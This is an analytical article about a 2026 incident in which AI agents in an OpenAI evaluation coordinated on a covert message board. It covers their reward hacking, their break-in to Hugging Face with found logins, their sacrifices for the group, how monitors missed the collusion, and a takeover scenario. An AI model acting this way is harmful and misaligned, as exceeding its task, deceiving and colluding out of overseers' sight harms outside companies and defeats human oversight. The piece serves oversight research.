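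Published accounts may also make the board look better organised than it was. Wijk and colleagues relied on AI models to read most of the transcripts. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk describes the models' analysis as "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The investigators also searched all the transcripts for team structures and coordination, but had no time to read much of the resulting analysis.

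The agents' most wasteful mistake was probably their wrong guess about the scorer, which they based on the ExploitGym paper. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents took less than four hours to develop a method that produced the flag for any task. Hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to fool a check that did not exist. The investigators did not carefully trace the agents' final submissions, so some agents may have submitted a calculated flag and passed. The others would have had little chance of hearing about it, because an agent stopped running once it submitted an answer.

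## Why agents joined, and why they helped one another

The agents lost days of work because they guessed wrong about the scorer, but the guess also gave them a reason to cooperate. An agent trying to solve its own task could learn little from agents with other tasks. Once it believed that its task had no solution, and that a strict scorer would reject any flag it got without solving the task, it had the same problem as hundreds of other agents.

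### How a faulty test created a common aim

ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the vulnerability named in the task, according to Wijk and colleagues. In a set of 898 tasks, that would be about 270 to 360, but OpenAI's models had failed to solve only 198 before the incident. If both figures are right, the models had already passed at least 70 of these tasks in some unintended way, which OpenAI's scorer allowed.

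The agents did not know this. They had been told to use only the named vulnerability or they would fail, and they expected the scorer to check. An agent with an impossible task could give up, submit a flag it expected the scorer to reject, or look for a way to make the scorer accept it.

Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some took greater risks as they put more effort into reasoning. He thinks the board contributed to this, almost as if working together had convinced the agents they could solve tasks that none of them could solve alone.

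A way into one program doesn't help an agent attacking a different one. But the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so a method of getting the scorer to accept a calculated flag would help all of them. Economists call something like this a public good, because everyone can use it even if only one agent does the work of finding it.

Traffic on the board fits this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the hardest 22% of the test. Relative to their numbers, those tasks came up about 47 times as often as the rest. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* identifies them as the 198 unsolved tasks, though it gives the total number of tasks as 989, probably by swapping two digits. Agents with hard tasks may also have run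 longer, which gave them more time to find the board and would exaggerate the difference.

Agents that had seen the calculated flag for their own task called themselves "poisoned". They expected the scorer to find the flag in their transcripts and disqualify them, even if they later found a legitimate solution. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag. Poisoned agents thought they had little left to lose, which made them more willing to take risks for the group.

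### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other models' attempts at the same or similar tests, which might show how the scorer worked. At about 08:00 UTC on July 9, the board's founder, PHASEONE10841, found a restricted dataset of this kind and asked the board whether anyone had a Hugging Face login.

At about 09:40 on July 10, an agent called 38148c found working logins on the internet and posted them. OpenAI says there were 14, all in one public dataset. For the rest of the day, agents tried to create accounts and asked for access to private datasets. Some of these requests succeeded, but Hugging Face's bot checks stopped other attempts.

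At about 04:40 on July 11, 38148c got internal files from a Hugging Face server. Another agent repeated this and posted the result, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. At about 16:00, JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

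Many of the agents stopped early on July 12, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. Interest had fallen by then, partly because the attack had produced nothing that helped the agents fool the scorer.

About 700 of the board's 1,200 agents (58%) took part. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began took part, which is at least 480 agents. At most about 220 of the other 670 or so did.

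Both figures are based on a broad definition of taking part. Wijk and colleagues included agents that did something clearly meant to support the attack, such as searching the internet for Hugging Face logins. Some of the 533 may have joined only briefly, and the number of agents that broke into anything themselves may be far below 700.

### The reasons agents gave

The busiest hour for joining was from about 08:00 to 09:00 on July 11. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined then and tag every reason they found:

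| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The tags add up to 367, so a typical agent had three or four reasons. The AI analysis also assigned each agent a main reason. For about 60% it was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. Even the second group may have wanted the records for clues about the scorer. Early coverage assumed the agents wanted an answer key, a mistake Platformer acknowledges making in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

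Nobody checked the tags carefully by hand, and they cover only a single hour in the morning, before JAN183411 and others began dividing the attack into lanes. Agents that joined in the afternoon may have acted on assignments more often.

Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. JAN183411 knew that another agent had searched one set of records and found nothing, but it continued because other records might exist, it had a large budget, and it could "help broader ecosystem".

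Helping peers comes last in the table, but it was common in the agents' other work. They usually shared discoveries freely, with no clear benefit to their own tasks. One reasoned that it might be unfair to keep a vulnerability to itself when others had deadlines too. An agent could easily have worked only on its own task and left the general research to others. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents doing this, although agents did prefer work that would also help their own tasks.

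### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents went further and ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of success. In one type of experiment, a volunteer tried to crash its target program to see whether an easier version that the agents had made would load in its place. If the easier version didn't load, the volunteer couldn't get the original back and would almost certainly fail. PHASEONE[big] often assigned a long-running agent to recruit volunteers from agents with little budget left.

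The recruiters could be insistent. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it was already poisoned and that the result could "save hundreds". KAM1196A wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that continuity and fairness favored going ahead. It appears to have decided to run the experiment, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it did.

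An agent called EARLY[big] had much more to lose, because it had a very large budget left when other agents asked it to end its run early for a trip-wire experiment. When it hesitated, they told it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". It then reasoned that its prospects were perhaps already near zero and agreed. The result of the experiment is unknown.

Axios says the agents "sacrificed their own", and the agents used similar language. One agent approved an experiment only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath". But every run was going to end anyway, so a volunteer gave up only its remaining budget and its chance of passing.

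How much altruism this required depends on what the volunteer expected to lose. Suppose it thinks that it has a chance q of passing if it carries on and none if it volunteers. Its experiment would raise the chances of N other agents by d each, and it values another agent's pass at a fraction w of its own. It should volunteer if:

$$wNd > q$$

If a sacrifice would raise 300 agents' chances of passing by one percentage point each, Nd is 3. An agent with an even chance of passing would then volunteer only if w were above about 0.17, meaning that it valued six other agents' passes at least as much as its own. An agent with a 1% chance would volunteer if w were above about 0.003. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a sacrifice by an agent that thinks it has already failed is weak evidence of strong altruism.

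Agent 49903, which had first proposed the trip-wires, decided against a risk of this kind. It had set up a more ambitious version and was about to submit, but it removed the script after estimating that the experiment could help in fewer than 5% of cases and might have more than a 20% chance of spoiling its own result.

The volunteers were wrong about what they were giving up, because even a poisoned agent could have passed with a calculated flag. The message to KAM1196A seems to ask it to submit a wrong flag on purpose. If the agent did so, it may have given up a pass to learn about a check that didn't exist.

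### Agents that held back

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues ran AI classifiers over samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded it was supposed to hack Hugging Face. Some agents considered whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did.

One agent refused to take part after it recognised another's uploads as malicious. A second had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to use the key because of the ethical risk, but kept exploring with stolen logins.

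Oddly, one agent seems to have objected to manipulating a person but not to breaking into a company's servers. The agent that had proposed emailing a dataset's owner wrote in a note that the plan was vetoed by an agent called 38148C. That was apparently the same agent that had found the logins and the first way into Hugging Face's files.

Another agent acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Its excuses for continuing were the impossible test task and what it had learned from the board about its peers.

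A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it but didn't look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead. One of these agents had found a private key in some logs and asked the other agents for urgent containment.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

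The agents' behaviour could have come from pursuing reward, from training to collaborate, from treating messages as instructions, or from a disposition to help copies of themselves. These explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | When agents should join or help | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of reward | When they are stuck and the group's work could raise their score | Help that costs an agent a pass it expected |
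| Training to collaborate | When other agents are present, especially in models with this training | The same behaviour in models without it |
| Deference to instructions | After an assignment, whoever sent it | Agents that join unasked or ignore orders |
| Disposition to help copies | Without a request or a return, and more for copies than for other models | Equal help for unrelated agents |

The pursuit of reward best explains why agents looked for a way around the test. NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a repost of an MIT Technology Review article, describes how this could have started in training. A model that solved a task in May with help from the first message board became more likely to use another board later.

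Explaining this behavior by reward doesn't require agents to think about reward. A habit that raised scores in training can continue where it no longer does, so the explanation fits many cases but is hard to disprove. Reward is a weaker explanation for generosity, because a tip benefits the run that uses it but usually not the run that posted it. Training could still reward posting if it scored agents as a group, or if agents that posted also tended to get useful replies.

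Training to collaborate could explain why agents joined and helped one another. OpenAI had trained HPIM to work with other agents, and an agent trained this way may treat any group of busy agents as its team. One agent new to the board reasoned almost immediately that it should perhaps join a particular lane.

Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 also sought out others to work with, so HPIM's particular training was not necessary for this behavior. It may still have made agents more likely to join, but checking this would require knowing what fraction of each model's runs joined after finding the board.

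Deference explains part of the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues say that agents may have taken the board's requests and assignments for instructions, and KAM1196A wrote that it should "obey collective". But only 25 of the 100 agents in the sample were tagged for an assignment or division of labour, and agents on the board sometimes ignored one another's orders. Agents may also have deferred less directly, by treating everyone else's joining as a kind of permission.

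The evidence that agents were especially loyal to copies of themselves is weaker than their talk of "peers" suggests. Most agents on the board ran on HPIM, so an HPIM agent that helped whoever was there would usually be helping a copy. The general helpfulness that developers train into assistants could therefore produce the same behaviour. Comparing how HPIM agents treated each other with how they treated Sol agents would be more informative.

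An agent might also volunteer without any loyalty to its copies. If it expects them to reason as it does, it might treat its own decision as a decision for all of them. If it volunteers, the others will too, and it may benefit from their experiments. KAM1196A weighed the total benefit to the group, but an agent can do that without reasoning this way.

Reward probably explains why so many agents looked for a way to cheat, while training to collaborate or general helpfulness better explains how they treated one another afterwards. Impossible tasks made the behaviour more likely, but the German wiki suggests they were not necessary.

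### A major warning or a faulty test

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, sees the incident as a sign of much worse to come. In an essay that Platformer quotes, she writes that it feels like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", which would start with the AI company.

She argues that another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden presence inside the company that runs them. She expects agents to be able to do this within about six months. They could then bring newer models into the group, weaken the systems meant to catch them, and gradually gain control over the development of their successors.

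Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also finds the cooperation alarming. He worries that AI systems coordinate better than people and act much faster. Dwarkesh Patel doubts that agents set up a lasting presence inside OpenAI after July 12, but he argues that the public evidence does not rule it out. OpenAI says that after it discovered the compromise, it removed the footholds it knew of and began rebuilding the affected systems.

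The less alarming view is that the agents were doing the task they were given, in a badly broken test with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI describes their actions as a "byproduct" of trying to solve the evaluation, and Fortune calls them an extended form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted.

The agents' behavior suggests that they weren't trying to keep control of the servers for its own sake. PHASEONE[big] seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once there was no sign of a link to the test. When Hugging Face revoked the logins on July 13, one agent told the board that a line of work was dead, and another took the errors for an overloaded service and decided to wait.

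The agents had an ordinary aim, but they pursued it with an attack they knew was out of scope, and 66 of the 100 had a tag for a broader interest in infrastructure or logins. Agents that rarely tried to deceive people may just have been focused on a scorer they thought was automatic. Fixing the faulty tasks would remove one reason to cheat, but in normal use agents will also get tasks they can't complete.

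Cotra's 50% is an impression on a scale nobody has defined, not a measurement or the probability of a takeover. The next step in her argument requires agents to want a lasting presence, which doesn't follow from their wanting to pass a test. As for Clark's comparison with people, the board's agents coordinated quickly and on a large scale, but often not well. They ignored holds, acted on wrong theories, and spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist.

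The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes OpenAI calling the incident a "warning shot" and listing reward hacking and persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among its causes. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says no lab has a robust solution to these problems.

The main remaining dispute is whether better tests and training will remove the behaviour or whether more capable models will carry it into new settings. The German wiki, where the task was harmless, is a reason to worry about new settings, but neither group shows that agents would seek lasting control of a company.

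### Why the reasoning text can't settle the matter

Most of the evidence about motives comes from the agents' chains of thought, and the same text often fits several explanations. EARLY[big] called its sacrifice rational when it thought its own prospects were near zero, which fits pursuit of reward. It also mentioned the value to the team, which fits altruism. It wrote this after other agents had told it to go ahead, which fits deference. Its reasoning may have led to the decision or may have justified a choice that training had already made likely.

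Some evidence suggests that the agents weren't writing for an audience. They seemed to believe that the scorer would not look at their reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that agents manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer. OpenAI also tries to avoid training on chains of thought. But even reasoning that isn't written to mislead anyone can leave out the cause of an agent's behaviour.

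The way the examples were selected and reported adds more uncertainty, and could make the agents look more generous than they were. OpenAI limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, so they paraphrased others. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had itself taken part, found and summarised examples for them. In one case, it described an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face repository without making clear that the change was deceptive.

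An experiment could separate the explanations better than more reading. Researchers could put Sol agents in a closed environment with a message board and write the other messages themselves. They could vary four things:

- whether the agent's own task has a solution;
- whether a message gives an order or only shares information;
- whether the sender appears to be a copy or another company's model;
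- whether helping can improve the agent's own score.

If reward is the main cause, agents should help much less when their own tasks are solvable and helping can't raise their scores. If deference is the main cause, the wording of the message should matter most, whereas loyalty to copies would make the sender's identity matter most. To test the effect of training to collaborate, researchers would need a second model without that training. If Sol agents gave up solvable tasks to help an unrelated model that had mentioned a problem without asking for help, reward, deference and loyalty to copies would all be poor explanations.

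## What overseers and outsiders could see

A single transcript was enough to show that OpenAI's agents were talking to one another in July. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent that came across the Artifactory board called the cache "a covert mailbox among agents" in its chain of thought. Finding out what the agents were doing together was much harder, because each transcript covers one agent and the plans were on the board.

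### Why watching runs one at a time can miss a group

A monitor, human or program, can catch an agent breaking a rule by reading one transcript, but will have more trouble when the agent's part looks minor. In the trip-wire project, for example, different agents had the idea, found the volunteers and ran the script. A recruiter's transcript might show little more than questions about other agents' remaining budgets. Agents also passed jobs on, so the one doing the work might not know who had started the project.

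Small changes in behaviour can also go unnoticed in each run and still add up. Suppose each run in a group creates slightly more files than an ordinary run, by an average of δ, and ordinary runs differ from one another by a standard deviation of σ. If a monitor adds up the files from n runs, the total stands out from normal variation by z standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{n\delta}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

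If δ is a fifth of σ, no single run would stand out. The total for 100 runs would be 2 standard deviations above normal, which could be chance, but the total for 1,200 runs would be almost 7 above. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that runs vary independently, which may not be true of copies of one model working on similar tasks.

The July agents were much less subtle. They posted dozens of messages each on average, so checks on single runs would probably have caught many of them if those checks had covered writing to Artifactory. But the checks could still have produced only a lot of separate alerts about odd directory names. Someone had to read the board to see that hundreds of agents were working on the same attack.

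### How each case came to light

OpenAI began its July security investigation because the agents had overloaded Artifactory. An alert on June 27 had already flagged unusual network activity, but according to the timeline on collusion.wiki, the responders traced it to evaluations and decided they didn't need to stop the run. If the agents had used Artifactory less heavily in early July, OpenAI might have taken longer to find the administrator account they had created.

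Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI to criticise its handling of these warnings. Casar (2026) says the company let evaluations continue after both the June alert and another on July 5. The claim about July seems too strong, since OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had paused a number of evaluations while it investigated.

Hugging Face found the attack on its own systems, shut the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI first announced that its models were responsible on July 21, according to a letter from US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026). An earlier letter from Casar concludes from the two companies' statements that the intrusion happened several days before OpenAI knew about it. So Hugging Face noticed the attack first, although OpenAI had the transcripts and the message board on its own computers.

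Two outside researchers, Von Arx and Byrd, found the German wiki in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents, Seetharaman and Satter report. They asked an AI model what kinds of web software an agent could write to when it had permission only to read, which is one way to narrow such a search. They recognised the wiki's visitors as agents because the visitors worked faster than people could and concentrated on the kind of technical questions that AI companies use in tests.

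The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody noticed the activity until then. That can't be quite right, because the wiki's moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since June. People at OpenAI had probably seen the pages too.

### How investigators reconstructed the July board

Wijk and colleagues had two records, a copy of the board and a set of transcripts, and could use each to check the other.

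OpenAI's copy of the cache held 20 million entries, and the investigators worked directly with the 1.2 million whose names began with "zz". An OpenAI researcher helped them check the other 18.8 million, which did not look like deliberate messages. AI agents then helped write search patterns that sorted about 93% of the "zz" entries by type and joined the pieces of files together. This left just over 70,000 messages and files.

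The missing transcripts were a bigger problem. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then another 200 or so, which it had selected for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then ran a larger check on about 300 messages and could trace roughly 30% of them.

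Most of the attack was therefore missing from the first set of transcripts, and the investigators could measure how much was missing only because they had the board. OpenAI later gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for the board's location. Allowing for overlap, the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts.

They repeated the test with the larger set and a new sample of 100 messages:

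| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that posted the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended earlier | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased the action | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the agent whose script probably posted the message, but not when | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

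The rows add up to 101, probably because one message appears in two of them. Wijk and colleagues count 99 messages with a known or likely author and conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample supports this slightly less firmly than the wording suggests, because with 99 messages out of 100, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%.

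Their estimate for the activity itself is a little over 90%, because some transcripts have gaps or stop too early. The test also covered only agents that wrote on the board, so it can't show how many others read it without posting.

The investigators also had to work out when things happened, because the transcripts recorded only approximate start and end times. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking its computer's clock, and estimated the times in between. Many of these readings came from internet access that the agents weren't supposed to have.

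The method was tested by removing about 139,000 known times one by one and predicting each from the others. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the known time, and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test also over-represented stretches with many clock readings. The estimated times are therefore reliable for tracing events hour by hour, but a claim that one agent had an idea minutes before another is less certain.

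### The limits of six days and an AI reading team

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between late July and mid-August. They spoke with nine of its researchers and used about $400,000 worth of AI models, which OpenAI provided free. That works out at about $300 per transcript, so analysing 20,000 runs at the same rate would cost about $6 million. The true cost could be much lower, because the investigators analysed some material repeatedly and many board transcripts were extremely long.

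Even the larger set of transcripts was incomplete. Container resets had erased the records of an estimated 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Agents had also made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators couldn't rule out others that were harder to spot. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a week after agents had regained administrator rights over Artifactory, so agents could have changed or deleted messages before then. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely, since they never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message.

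Much of what remained was hard to understand. The agents used "causal" to mean a scorer that would check how they had obtained a flag, and "oracle" apparently to mean the information an experiment might produce. Their chains of thought used the same shorthand. When the investigators paraphrased this reasoning, they marked the parts they were unsure of, and sometimes they could only write "unknown".

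GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when it made a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators noticed that an analysis had played down an agent's deception, they asked a second analysis agent to review the case. It replied that the first analysis may have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

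Sol agents had also been on the board, so the analyst could have been protecting the agents it was studying. Wijk and colleagues worried that reading so much about collusion might make Sol more likely to collude. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have caught any. GPT-5.6 Terra, which sorted the messages by project, was also an OpenAI model, so it was only a weak independent check.

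These problems affect some findings more than others. The counts of files and signed messages come mainly from text searches that another team could repeat. The figure of 700 attackers depends on an AI model's judgement of what each agent was doing, and the findings about why agents joined depend on it even more.

The investigators think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's mistakes. But people could not have read all the transcripts in six days, so without the AI, most would probably have gone unread.

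### What the wiki could reveal about its authors

Each group of observers had different evidence:

| Observers | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues | The board, transcripts and chains of thought | Almost everything before July 7 or after July 13 |
| Hugging Face | Logs of the agents' actions on its own systems | The agents' reasoning |
| Readers of the German wiki | Posts, names and network addresses | The agents' reasoning, instructions and model |

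Server logs can give a detailed record of what agents did. The law firm Steptoe reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from its own logs. But people reading the logs still have to guess why an agent acted as it did.

The first clues linking the wiki posts to OpenAI were each fairly weak. ICTbusiness reports that about 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 edits on DSEWiki came from Microsoft Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies. The remaining 250 or so edits may have come from the same agents, since those agents also used other cloud providers and the anonymity network Tor. About half the agents had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, but an agent can choose any name.

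Another company running OpenAI's models on Azure could in principle have produced both clues, since its agents might also have called themselves OpenAI agents.

The best clue that the agents were OpenAI's came from the wiki's public log of visitors' network addresses. The researchers found OpenAI-related addresses there from June 21, a day before the edits stopped, which would be hard to explain if the agents belonged to another company. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents on the German wiki were its own, but there has been no such confirmation for most of the other sites that volunteers found.

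Reuters reports that investigators linked those sites to the wiki by looking for identical strings of data, similar usernames, or the same obscure questions. An identical long string is better evidence than a similar name because two unrelated groups are unlikely to produce the same one by chance. But it only links one set of posts to another and doesn't link either set to a company. Reuters could not verify each claim individually.

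It is harder to tell from a post why it was written than who wrote it. The wiki shows that agents shared answers and prepared a backup page when they saw deletions, and Seetharaman and Satter describe messages about evading detection. But a backup page would be equally useful to an agent hiding from OpenAI and to one that only wanted to keep its answers online. Without the agents' chains of thought, readers can't tell how often the agents knew they were breaking a rule, or whether they cared who was watching.

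In the July transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. The clearest examples of deception were innocent-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious uploads.

Readers can still misjudge the agents' motives when they have this evidence. Blumenthal claims in his letter that agents planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider operation, citing the METR and Redwood report's account of the trip-wires. In that account, the agents that volunteered risked their own tasks to learn about the scorer, and none acted as a decoy.

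### Whether a readable board helps overseers

Overseers who find a plainly worded board can read what a whole group of agents has been saying without working out which of tens of thousands of runs to open. Outsiders would probably never have learned about the wiki agents if the agents had communicated inside OpenAI's systems.

An overseer reading the July board could also have seen a warning in time to act. The board's founder asked for a Hugging Face login almost 45 hours before internal files first leaked from a Hugging Face server.

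Written messages also leave evidence. Steptoe suggests that agents' notes could have legal consequences in the United States, where each side in a lawsuit can be required to hand over data as well as documents.

A public board may help the agents more than their overseers for as long as the overseers don't read it. The wiki was open to everyone, and the agents still used it for weeks. On Artifactory, other agents could use a post within minutes, while even the investigators struggled to read many of the messages.

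Leaving a board open to watch it would also be risky. On July 10, an agent posted working logins that others could use immediately, so the attack would have continued to develop while an overseer waited to learn more.

Agents may not keep posting so openly. In July, one agent considered keeping a method off the board because the affected service might fix the weakness if many agents exploited it. Wijk and colleagues were unsure how to interpret this single example. But it suggests that agents can see a downside to sharing, and closing boards might teach them to hide messages instead. For now, the best argument for the readable boards of 2026 is that the alternatives would be worse for overseers.

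### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

Chains of thought may become less useful in future investigations. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable", according to Blumenthal's letter. The letter adds that Astra showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it was aware of monitoring. Nolan reports that OpenAI's evaluations found a substantial decline in how much Astra's chain of thought can reveal about possible misbehaviour.

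In his letter, Blumenthal asks OpenAI about two design changes, "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth". Such terms usually describe a model that passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes the next piece of text. More of its reasoning then happens in numbers that people can't read. He also writes that safety researchers, including some OpenAI relied on for the Hugging Face investigation, have warned that such changes could make a similar investigation harder.

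This would matter most for questions about motive. In July, chains of thought showed that agents knew the attack was outside their task, that many had misunderstood the scorer, and that hardly any considered telling a human. From the actions alone, an investigator would have seen hundreds of agents break into a company and might reasonably have concluded that they wanted to steal an answer key.

Astra's developer could still see its actions and its messages to other agents. Two agents that communicate through an outside system have to put something there, whatever reasoning led to it. As the chain of thought becomes less informative, the messages matter more as evidence, and the developer's position becomes more like that of the people who read the German wiki.

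### Who knew about the wiki, and when

OpenAI has not said publicly when it learned of the wiki agents. The available evidence comes from server logs, unnamed sources and the company's own statements:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 21 | OpenAI-related addresses first visit the wiki | Server logs |
| June 22 | The agents' edits stop, except for a brief return in July | Edit history |
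| June 26 | 33 OpenAI-related addresses visit | Server logs |
| August 26 | Reports on the Hugging Face attack appear without an explicit mention of the wiki | The reports |
| "Weeks" before September 4 | OpenAI officials know of the incident | Two people familiar with the matter |
| September 5 | OpenAI acknowledges the incident | Its statement |
| September 7 | The European Commission confirms that OpenAI has sent it an incident report | The Commission |

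The visits on June 26, four days after the edits stopped, account for 30% of all the activity that the collusion.wiki researchers attribute to people at OpenAI. The burst looks like staff sharing a link, but it doesn't show who the visitors were or how much they understood. No one has explained how OpenAI found the wiki.

June 21 was almost eleven weeks before the story broke, but Reuters' sources said only that officials had known for "weeks". Both accounts could be true if some employees saw the wiki in June and senior people heard about it later.

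Seetharaman and Satter also report, citing four people, that some investigators inside OpenAI had wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of agent activity but met resistance from others, including legal advisers. An OpenAI spokesperson called claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident "false". The denial doesn't address resistance from anyone outside the legal team, or when OpenAI found out.

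Nolan says that unnamed employees described pressure from executives to keep quiet. Reuters reported that OpenAI had kept the incident secret, but it did not mention such pressure and identified its sources only as people familiar with the matter.

In a statement on September 5, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the wiki case, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's explanation is that it considered the case similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company also called for more transparency about such cases.

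Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers who reported the wiki, told Axios that OpenAI should have disclosed it immediately. The wiki's similarity to earlier cases is not a strong reason for not disclosing it, since the agents used somebody else's website and left a volunteer to clean up.

No US law required OpenAI to disclose the case, but it may have had a legal duty to report it in Europe. Nolan explains that the EU's AI Act gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe ones. The Commission would not say when OpenAI's report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it met either deadline.

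The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation are also in dispute. Casar describes it as six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators". Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms had made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal argued that groups such as METR depend on future access to the companies they investigate.

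Wijk and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and they stand by their conclusions.

The criticism is strongest on the investigation's scope. The investigators had nearly complete records of the main board for one week, after OpenAI twice gave them more data. But OpenAI chose the dates, and the agreed questions covered only the attack on Hugging Face. The last wiki edits, on July 1 and 2, fell within the official period of June 26 to July 13, but the investigators were not looking for them.

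### Why the known cases don't give a total

Estimating how many self-created spaces exist from the number people have found requires knowing how likely a search is to find one. If volunteers have found 14 sites and had a 50% chance of finding each one, there were probably about 28; if the chance was 5%, about 280. Nobody knows the chance, and it must differ greatly between a public wiki and a store inside a company.

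Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals, and sometimes solve it by comparing two independent searches. If one team finds n₁ sites, another finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, an estimate of the total is:

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Two teams that each found 10 sites, with 5 in common, would estimate a total of 20. But if both teams searched for the same phrases from the German wiki, they would tend to find the same sites. With 9 in common, the estimate would fall to about 11, even though the real number had not changed. Most of the volunteers started from the published wiki posts, so this method would probably underestimate the total.

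Some traces have also disappeared. One of the other wikis, for instance, keeps only edits of more than 100 characters, so any short message an agent left there can't be recovered. None of these searches can find messages that agents exchanged inside a developer's own systems.

OpenAI is in a much better position to count its own cases because it can search its transcripts and network records. Blumenthal has asked it for a list of every site and channel its agents used to coordinate. He also quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. Casar asked how often OpenAI's models got onto the internet without permission during training and testing. He says the company's August 31 reply mentioned earlier activity in May and June in a footnote but gave no number.

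## Which containment measures have been proposed

When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, it removed the agents' messages but left them a way to write new ones. Nextgov reports that two days later, agents had found another way to leave messages through the same service. Clearing a board removes the messages earlier agents left for new ones, but to keep agents from rebuilding it, a developer has to change the agents, their tasks or the systems they can reach. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made some changes of each kind, though most of the evidence on how well these work comes from the companies themselves.

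### Tasks that agents can finish or hand back

A developer can first act to prevent a board when it chooses the tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm that every task can be solved in principle. According to Anthropic, agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it, which makes them more likely to go outside the test's scope. This check would probably have kept many agents off the Artifactory board, where nearly all the tasks discussed came from the hardest part of the test. It would have helped less with the German wiki, where agents mainly lacked time.

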